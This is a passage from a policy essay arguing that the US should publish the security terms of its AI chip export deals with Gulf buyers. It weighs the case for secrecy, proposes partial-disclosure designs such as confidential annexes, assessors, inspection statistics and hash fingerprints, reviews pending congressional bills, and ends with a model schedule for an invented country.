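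In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspectors' access to help overthrow him. His obstruction then looked like evidence of hidden weapons.

The maximum depends on which other secrets are "colocated" with the thing inspected. Chips are easy to inspect because an inspector who counts them learns little else. Usage logs are much harder, because checking that no barred company rents the chips requires seeing who does, and the customers may include Emirati ministries. The UAE's armed forces are on the American list of approved users, and G42's chairman is the country's national security adviser. Washington could learn things from the logs that Abu Dhabi would rather keep secret. The Cloud Act raised the same kind of worry.

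The stakes are lower than in Iraq, since the United States would probably punish a Gulf partner by cutting off its chips rather than attacking it. More importantly, the model concerns what the *inspecting government* sees. It supports limits on inspectors and confidentiality for the logs, but gives no reason to hide the rule inspectors apply or, as at Parchin, who collects the evidence. Publishing the limits on inspectors could even help a buyer, because its other customers could check what American officials are barred from inspecting.

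### Concessions that every later buyer would demand

Suppose the UAE persuades Washington to accept yearly reports instead of quarterly ones because BIS already keeps an officer in the country. If the term is public, the next buyer will ask for it too, even if it has no such officer. American negotiators must then agree or explain to a partner why they trust it less. Private terms let them fit each agreement to the risk and make it easier to keep strict terms with one buyer after giving generous terms to another. Other buyers are watching the UAE deal, which The Star described as a possible "blueprint" for American AI diplomacy.

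Other buyers can already see the main US concession to the UAE, because the July rule that freed G42 from needing chip licences is in the Federal Register. Secrecy hides only whatever the UAE accepted in exchange. If those terms were public, American negotiators could ask the next buyer to accept them too.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, supports the Gulf sales and wants the deals to set a precedent. In his view, the November 2025 approvals mattered because they created a legal route for much larger ones. In January 2026 he proposed turning them into a "plug-and-play" framework that other Gulf states, East Africa and South Asia could join.

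Soliman wants Commerce to publish its security requirements. Data centres take a long time to plan and finance, and faster AI chips soon replace the current ones, so a builder that learns late that its site fails a condition loses part of its return to the delay. If the requirements were published, builders could design for them from the start and chipmakers could judge which orders are likely to win approval. Soliman also wants a set timeline between approval and delivery, and thinks clear standards would encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese.

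His argument covers the requirements that apply to everybody, and it would be stronger with an example of a project that vague terms had stopped. Publishing those requirements would also make it harder for officials to bargain over investment and other matters in the name of security. In October 2025, G42 told Semafor that its safeguards were built to "meet and exceed license conditions", while its own licences were still held up in negotiations. American companies got theirs after the UAE made plans for reciprocal investment. Had the standard been public, G42 could have tried to show that it met it, and officials would have had to admit if they were holding out for something else. The idea that officials want to keep this freedom is speculation, but it would explain why a government might resist advice from a supporter of its own deals.

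The worry about precedent is most persuasive when one buyer gets a concession, such as a waiver or a longer deadline, because of its particular circumstances. It is less persuasive for requirements common to all buyers, since those are not concessions.

### Companies' trade secrets

A chip agreement can contain information that a competitor would pay for. AMD could learn from Nvidia's delivery dates which customers are waiting, and a rival could use a cloud company's customer list to decide whom to approach. Carnegie and Carson treat such material as the commercial equivalent of an intelligence source, since competitors adapt once they see it. They add that governments sometimes withhold company figures that could help the government's side in a trade dispute, because disclosure might hurt the companies.

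In a dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea withheld its companies' input costs, saying that disclosure would put them at a disadvantage. Outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting real secrets or hiding evidence against itself. When an American company asks Commerce to withhold a security term, the public likewise cannot tell whether the company is protecting a real secret or hiding something unfavorable.

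Governments often respond by publishing a conclusion without the details, which intelligence officials call "scrubbing". Carnegie and Carson object that the missing details are often the ones people need to judge the claim, and that the government usually has a stake in being believed. The phrase "rigorous security requirements" has both problems, because it doesn't say what the requirements are and Commerce wants the sale to look safe.

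Carnegie and Carson propose confidential disclosure to an international organisation that can keep secrets and has a reputation for neutrality. Its experts compare the sensitive material with other evidence and publish their findings without revealing it. Carnegie and Carson argue that this protection leads governments to share more and makes violations harder to get away with. Their book draws on interviews and data from 106 organisations, according to *Spring 2021 (35.1) Review* (2021), a notice in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*.

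This is probably the best scholarly case for secrecy in a chip deal, but it supports hiding evidence about compliance, not the terms themselves. World Trade Organization members can read the trade rules even when they can't read a company's accounts. Also, no neutral organisation receives such evidence from the Gulf deals. BIS can keep it confidential, but BIS is part of the department that made the deals.

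Carnegie and Carson also expect governments to use their discretion selfishly. A state has reason to reveal a rival's violation if it can protect its sources, but it mostly has reason to keep quiet about a friend's violation and settle the matter privately. If they are right, Washington would be least likely to report breaches by the partners it has chosen for these deals.

Trade secrecy covers prices, delivery schedules, customers' names and the equipment a supplier has chosen, though some of these lose their value with age. Publishing a KYC rule that requires an operator to identify every owner with a stake above 10 per cent would not reveal who those owners are. Because the rule is the government's, no company can reasonably claim it as a trade secret.

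### Terms that officials can tighten quickly

Laws change too slowly to keep up with smugglers' methods. If BIS discovers that a front company has passed an operator's checks, it may want a new check in place the same day. A private amendment doesn't have to be drafted for publication and doesn't warn the front company. It also lets the buyer accept a stricter term without publicly backing down.

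In a 2025 submission to the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, the United States praised non-binding agreements for their "flexibility" and for needing few formal procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. This is a reason to keep agreements informal, but it does not justify secrecy, because a flexible agreement can also be public. Congress had already required the State Department to publish the more significant non-binding agreements.

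The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can move quickly in public too. It filed its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later, as Morrison Foerster reported. BIS invited comments only after the rule was binding. The three days exclude the time BIS spent writing the rule, and changing one licence would surely be quicker than changing ten parts of the export regulations, as this rule did. But BIS presumably spent most of that time deciding what to require, and a private amendment would need the same decision.

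Officials can also loosen a private term as quickly as they can tighten it. In *Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers*, Deeks suggests that states may sometimes see a secret agreement as "the best of both worlds", a short-term gain along with a law-abiding public image. A government that relaxes its terms but still calls them rigorous gets much the same benefit.

The need to act quickly justifies delaying publication while an operator repairs a weakness or investigators follow a suspect. Once the repair is finished or the case is over, BIS can publish the new requirement without slowing anything down. Other operators would then know to make the same check.

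## Ways to publish part of the terms

Governments can publish more than a press release without publishing the full text, because outside parties need different information. A senator deciding whether to oppose the Qatar deal needs all of its terms, including the licence conditions, while a company planning a data centre in Riyadh mostly needs to know what BIS will ask of it.

| Outside party | What they are trying to decide | What they need |
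|---|---|---|
| Legislators and their cleared staff | Whether to block, change or fund a deal | The full text, licence conditions, amendments and side letters |
| Auditors such as GAO | Whether officials and operators did what they promised | The full text, inspection files, usage logs and entry to the sites |
| Researchers, journalists and the public | Whether something they have found is a breach, and whether the safeguards work | The duties and the yearly results |
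| Other buyers, builders and investors | What they would have to promise, and at what cost | The standard that applies to every buyer |

Commerce can meet the needs of legislators and auditors in confidence. ECRA already lets committee leaders demand the records, though it would be simpler for Commerce to send them every agreement automatically. Auditors' needs are harder to meet, because no American law gives GAO the right to enter a data centre in Doha. The agreement itself has to grant that right.

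### The minimum public set

Everyone else can see the terms only if they are published. The set below has the six elements of a testable term, plus the chip ceiling and three items that keep the published terms from going out of date or misleading readers.

| Item | Why outsiders need it | Risk in publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every document in the deal, by title and date | A side letter could otherwise change the terms unseen | Very low |
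| Who owes each duty | An owner, an operator and a reseller could each blame the others | Low; company registers often name them |
| What each duty covers, with the chip ceiling, sites by city and an end date | Outsiders can compare these with imports and site capacity | Low; satellites already show the sites |
| The threshold for each duty | No evidence can prove a breach without one | Some buyers may be embarrassed |
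| Who checks, by what method, and the minimum frequency | Silence means little if nobody looked | Low, if dates stay secret |
| What the operator reports, and how soon | This shows whether BIS would learn of a breach | Low |
| What follows a breach | Outsiders can judge how officials respond | Officials lose some room to bargain |
| Yearly results | The duties alone don't show whether anyone keeps them | A result could alert a suspect |
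| Amendments and waivers | The published terms may no longer apply | A change could reveal an unrepaired weakness |

The threshold and the penalty are the terms negotiators would dispute. An agreement can set a threshold without naming China, and it can set a minimum penalty, such as a halt in shipments, while leaving officials free to do more. The risks in the last two rows are temporary and justify delaying publication by some months.

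Customers' names and prices are missing from the set. Journalists would certainly like to have them, but they can test the duties without them.

### A public text with a confidential annex

The most familiar design splits the agreement into a public text and a confidential annex. Officials write a standard public text with blanks for the buyer, the sites and the quantities. They then review it clause by clause and move a detail to the annex only if publishing it would help an attacker, expose a detection method or reveal a trade secret. The public text lists the subjects the annex covers and prevails wherever the two conflict, as the rocket agreement with Brazil prevails over its launch plans. Commerce could publish licence conditions in the same form by using the Secretary's power to release them in the national interest.

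The weak point of this method is that an official can pass off an important limit as a technical detail and put it in the confidential annex. It would help to have a rule that the annex may add detail but may not change the threshold, the penalty or who owes a duty. Outsiders can't see whether the drafters followed that rule, so somebody who has read both parts has to confirm that they did.

### Independent assessors and FedRAMP

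That person could be an independent assessor, who inspects the annex, the logs and the buildings, then publishes a conclusion. Britain's oversight board for Huawei's equipment worked roughly like this. The American government also does this on a much larger scale for the cloud services its agencies buy.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. Its long-standing process has five steps:

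1. The programme publishes its requirements, drawn from the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue. The low baseline has about 150 controls, the moderate one about 320 and the high one about 410.
2. A cloud company writes a security plan that explains how its service meets each control.
3. An accredited assessor tests the service and writes a report, with a list of the weaknesses it found.
4. A federal agency reads the plan and the report and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
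5. The company sends the government regular scans for vulnerabilities, and an assessor returns every year.

Anyone can download the FedRAMP security controls. The public FedRAMP Marketplace website lists each approved service with its level, its assessor and the agencies that use it. Access to the security plan, the test report and the list of weaknesses is restricted, mostly to government staff who need them. Since 2025, FedRAMP has been moving towards a faster route called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence, but it still publishes the requirements.

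Through FedRAMP, the US government publishes hundreds of detailed security requirements for systems it depends on, including the controls that protect its own sensitive data. It is hard to see why the equivalent list for a data centre in Abu Dhabi has to be secret.

The process has two weaknesses that a chip scheme would inherit. The cloud company normally chooses and pays its assessor, who may not want to lose the client. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning assessors from a list and paying them from a common fund. Assessors also depend on what the company tells them. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China, supervised by American "digital escorts", to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. It also reported that a security plan Microsoft gave the department did not mention China. The escorts knew whom they were supervising, and a published rule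 on where support staff may work would have given them a specific requirement to cite if they raised concerns.

FedRAMP is designed to protect a customer's data from outsiders, so its assessors have little reason to ask whether the customer is a front for a Chinese company. An assessor of a Gulf data centre would need extra requirements on customers' ownership, remote access and the number of chips. The published conclusion should give a separate result for each duty ("met", "met with exceptions" or "not met"), because a single overall pass could hide a failure on remote access at a site with good physical security.

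### Yearly figures, notices of change and delayed release

Yearly statistics are cheaper than an assessor. BIS would count its inspections, the breaches it confirmed and the penalties it imposed, and publish the figures for each buyer. The number of inspections matters as much as the number of breaches. Suppose *n* inspections all find nothing. The highest breach rate that is still consistent with this, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

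**b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

Here *b* is the long-run share of inspections that would find a breach. The formula assumes that inspections are independent and that an inspector always notices a breach.

| Inspections, all clean | Highest breach rate still consistent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78 per cent |
| 12 | 22 per cent |
| 60 | 5 per cent |

A report of "no breaches found" means almost nothing after two inspections but is fairly reassuring after sixty. Inspectors miss some breaches, so the upper limit on the breach rate is higher than it would be if inspections caught everything. Publishing the statistics also gives officials a reason to look less hard, since every breach they find makes the deal look worse. Publishing the inspection method along with the count makes this a bit harder, because readers can see when BIS has replaced site visits with phone calls.

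Annual figures are too slow for disclosing changes in the terms. Under a notice rule, BIS would announce each amendment or waiver within, say, 15 days, naming the duty and whether the change makes it stricter or looser. If the change repairs a weakness, BIS could delay the notice until the operator has finished the repair. The rule would not cover informal leniency, because officials who stop enforcing a term without formally amending or waiving it would have nothing to announce.

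Terms that remain in the annex can be released after a delay. When they sign, the parties set a date on which the annex will become public, except for any item that an official gives a written reason to withhold. Five years after the last delivery would be a reasonable default, because AI chips last only three to five years. For Qatar, whose authorisation runs through 2028, that could mean 2033. Historians and the negotiators of later deals would benefit, but legislators would get the annex long after they could do anything about the sale. Some details also remain dangerous to disclose for as long as the building is in use, so a single release date would not suit every item.

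### A fingerprint of the confidential text

If the annex stays secret until 2033, a cryptographic hash can later prove that it is the one the parties signed. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

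On the day of signature, Commerce would compute and publish:

**h = SHA-256(r ‖ m)**

Here *m* is the confidential text, *r* is a long random number that Commerce keeps with it, and ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. Anyone who later receives *m* and *r* can repeat the calculation. If the result matches the published *h*, the text is unaltered. A committee's staff could use this to check in a few seconds that Commerce had given them the signed version, without revealing any of the annex.

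The random number stops outsiders from guessing the text. If the annex followed a known template with six blanks and ten plausible values for each, it would have only a million possible versions. An ordinary laptop could hash them all in seconds and find the one that matched. With a 256-bit random number, a guesser would also have to try up to 2^256 values of *r*, which is far beyond any computer.

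Commerce could go further and publish a separate fingerprint for each clause, each with its own random number. This would reveal unannounced amendments. If the fingerprint of clause 12 changed in May 2027, for example, everybody would know that the clause had changed, though not how.

A fingerprint doesn't show whether the terms are strict or whether anybody follows them, and it doesn't cover side letters that the parties didn't hash. The match will fail if an official saves the document in a different format and deletes the original, even if the wording is the same. Both governments and at least one congressional committee should therefore keep the exact file and the random number. Publishing a fingerprint costs almost nothing, so these limits are weak reasons not to do it.

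### Disclosure as a condition of public finance

Lenders can require disclosure without a change to export law. There is a precedent in the environmental rules for export credits, the loans and guarantees that governments provide to help their companies sell abroad. In the early 2000s, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on "Common Approaches" to environmental and social risk, which they have revised several times since.

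Under these rules, an export credit agency sorts large projects by their likely impact. Category A is for the most harmful. The agency should publish the name, location and description of each Category A project, and say where people can get the impact assessment, at least 30 days before it makes a final commitment. An agency that withholds this information for exceptional reasons should explain why. Each year, agencies also publish information on the projects they supported in the two higher categories.

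The Export-Import Bank could treat AI exports similarly and publish the minimum set of security terms 30 days before it commits money. Publishing them at designation under the American AI Exports Program would be too early, because a consortium may not have a buyer yet. By the time of a loan, the consortium has a buyer, a site and a contract. The requirement could also apply to the equity investments, co-financing and feasibility studies that Pillsbury lists among the support designated packages might receive from federal agencies. Congress renews the bank's charter every few years and could add the requirement then.

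A data centre with its own large gas-fired power station might already fall into Category A. The public could then read about its emissions before the bank approved the loan, but not about who may use its chips.

A disclosure condition tied to finance applies only to buyers that want the money. Gulf governments with sovereign wealth funds can pay for their own chips, so the condition would probably have more effect in poorer countries that join the export programme later. China isn't an OECD member, and an exporter could complain that a Chinese rival offers credit without such a condition. Exporters have made the same complaint about the environmental rules, but those rules have lasted more than twenty years.

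### The bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' defence bill of 8 December 2026, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes three measures on AI chips and chipmaking: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The House had not yet voted on the bill. The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, so it does not concern the terms for a data centre.

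The AI OVERWATCH Act copies the review process for arms sales. Under the June 2026 text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), BIS would have to send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees a copy of the application and the proposed licence at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports, or 60 days for notices sent over the summer. The package would include the number and type of chips, the end user, "any and all license conditions", and an explanation of how those conditions keep the chips from helping a hostile military. No current law gives Congress this much information about a chip sale without a request.

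But the review covers only China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and any other arms-embargoed country that the Secretary of State adds. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are not on the list. The text does not require the notices to be published, and the confidentiality clause would presumably cover them because the review would become part of ECRA.

Khawam (2026) argues in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that notification brings security decisions into public view and gives journalists and citizens something to debate. That is true of arms sales, where the law requires publication, but it is less convincing for this bill. Under the June text, the only licensing information that a resolution to block a sale can include is the end user and the quantity and specifications of the chips. A senator could publicly oppose the sale of 50,000 chips to a named company, but her resolution couldn't include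 the weak condition that made her object. The version introduced in December 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), had no such limit and gave these resolutions a fast track in both chambers, which the June text drops.

One part of the AI OVERWATCH Act would make security requirements public, and it concerns the Gulf. A "trusted United States person", in practice a large American cloud company, could send chips to most countries without a licence if it kept ownership and control of them. BIS would first have to ask for public comments and then issue regulations for trusted companies covering physical security, cybersecurity, remote access, the repair and disposal of chips, know-your-customer checks and a yearly audit or attestation. The company would also have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

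If trusted companies owned and controlled the 200,000 chips for American-operated data centres in Qatar, those chips would no longer need licences. A published standard would replace the unpublished licence conditions, which would clearly benefit outsiders. However, the text refers to the company establishing "reasonable security standards". BIS might write the details into the regulation, or it might let each company write its own and keep them private.

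The Chip Security Act applies to exports to every foreign country, including the Gulf states. Under its June text, Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the final rule on tracking would be public, but Commerce could vary the requirement by region and by company without having to announce the variations. The rule "may" require companies to report chips whose location they can't confirm, so Commerce could leave that requirement out.

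Commerce could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current end user. This would be the best available evidence on diversion, but the bill expressly applies ECRA's confidentiality clause to the record. Congress would get unclassified reports on the technology, with classified annexes if needed, and 30 days' notice before Commerce waived any requirement. Committees could publish the reports, but the bill does not require them to.

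| Bill | Who would learn more | Would a security term become public? |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Two committees, about sales to China and other listed countries | Possibly the standard for trusted American companies; no terms for a Gulf buyer |
| Chip Security Act | BIS and three committees | The general tracking rule; no chip records and no terms for one buyer |
| MATCH Act | Nobody, on this subject | No |

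The December bill may differ from these texts. Chris McGuire, the former official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, whereas the June text had no end date. He also said it would make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips.

Support for the bills is broad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. It approved the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). In the Senate, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren lead the companion to AI OVERWATCH (FDD Action, 2026). By July the Senate's leading package of amendments to the defence bill was due to include all three bills (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The conservative think tank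 American Compass wrote to congressional leaders in favour. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation backed AI OVERWATCH (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*).

The scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed then brought in more Republicans. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported on 24 November that a bill might have enough votes to override a veto. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

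The opponents include Nvidia's Jensen Huang. David Sacks of the White House replied "Correct" to a post calling AI OVERWATCH an assault on presidential authority. A trade group whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google asked Congress in September to leave the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. It argued that foreign buyers would distrust American technology if the government even appeared to be gaining more control over it. Roll Call reports that Anthropic was a notable exception to the industry's lobbying. The Chinese government has also objected. According to Khawam, an earlier chip bill passed the Senate but dropped out of the previous defence bill after pressure from the White House and Nvidia.

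The trade group's worry about trust is fair for chip tracking but is a poor argument against disclosure, because a foreign buyer that fears hidden American control would have more reason to be suspicious if it couldn't read the rules.

### A model schedule for 100,000 chips

The schedule below is for an invented country, Arvania. Arvania Compute, a state company, owns two data centres, and Halden Cloud, an American company, operates them. Halden is responsible for each duty unless the schedule names someone else.

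| Subject | Public text |
|---|---|
| Documents | The agreement, this schedule, a confidential annex with eight items, and four export licences. No other document changes the duties below. |
| Chips | No more than 100,000 chips, with a combined performance of no more than 6 billion TPP, at two sites in Port Arvan. Deliveries end on 31 December 2029. A replacement does not count towards the limit if BIS confirms that Halden has destroyed or returned the failed chip. |
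| Physical access | Both sites meet the high baseline of NIST SP 800-53B. Only people whom BIS has cleared enter the server halls. Halden keeps entry logs for two years. |
| Remote access | Halden supplies no computing power to any company that is based in Macau or Country Group D:5, or has a parent company there. |
| KYC | Before opening an account, Halden identifies every owner of 10 per cent or more of the customer, up to the ultimate parent. It repeats the check every year. |
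| Model weights | Any hall that holds an American company's weights meets RAND's SL3. |
| Checks | BIS inspects each site at least four times a year, at least once without notice. It counts a sample of chips by serial number and reads the usage logs itself. An assessor chosen by BIS examines both sites every year. GAO may enter with BIS. |
| Reports | Halden gives BIS the location of every chip each quarter and reports a suspected breach within 72 hours. |
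| Breach | BIS stops deliveries until Halden has fixed the breach. If a barred company has used the chips, or more than 100 chips are missing, BIS suspends the authorisation and Arvania helps to recover missing chips. |
| Publication | BIS publishes inspections, breaches, penalties and the assessor's conclusions every March, and amendments and waivers within 15 days, or after the repair if they respond to a weakness. It publishes a confirmed breach within 90 days, or within a year if an investigation is still open. It publishes a fingerprint of each annex item on signature. |

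The ceiling uses two units so that it still limits total computing power as chips improve. It allows an average of 60,000 TPP per chip, and a buyer that chose chips with twice that average could have only 50,000 of them.

The relevant committees, GAO, BIS and the assessor receive the annex in full. The public sees this list of what it contains:

| Withheld item | Reason | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Floor plans, camera positions and guard rotas | They would help an intruder | When the site closes |
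| Network layouts, equipment versions and unrepaired flaws | They would help a hacker | Flaws in general terms after repair; the rest when Halden replaces the equipment |
| Alarm settings for unusual workloads | Customers could stay just below them | When Halden replaces them |
| Dates of surprise inspections and the way BIS picks its sample | Halden could prepare | Dates in the next yearly results; the method when BIS changes it |
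| Customers' names and usage logs | Trade secrets; some customers are Arvanian ministries | Only the name of a customer in a confirmed breach |
| Prices and delivery dates | Competitors could use them | Two years after the last delivery |
| Names of cleared staff | A foreign intelligence service could approach them | Never |
| Serial numbers and rack positions | A smuggler could copy the numbers, and a thief could use the positions | Serial numbers of chips that BIS confirms are missing |

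If a journalist learned in 2027 that a Chinese company was renting 500 chips in Port Arvan, they could tell from the schedule that this was a breach, because the limit for such customers is zero. But someone would first have to reveal the rental. The schedule also provides for fairly few inspections. Eight visits in a year that found no breach would be consistent with a breach rate as high as 31 per cent, so BIS also has to read the logs.
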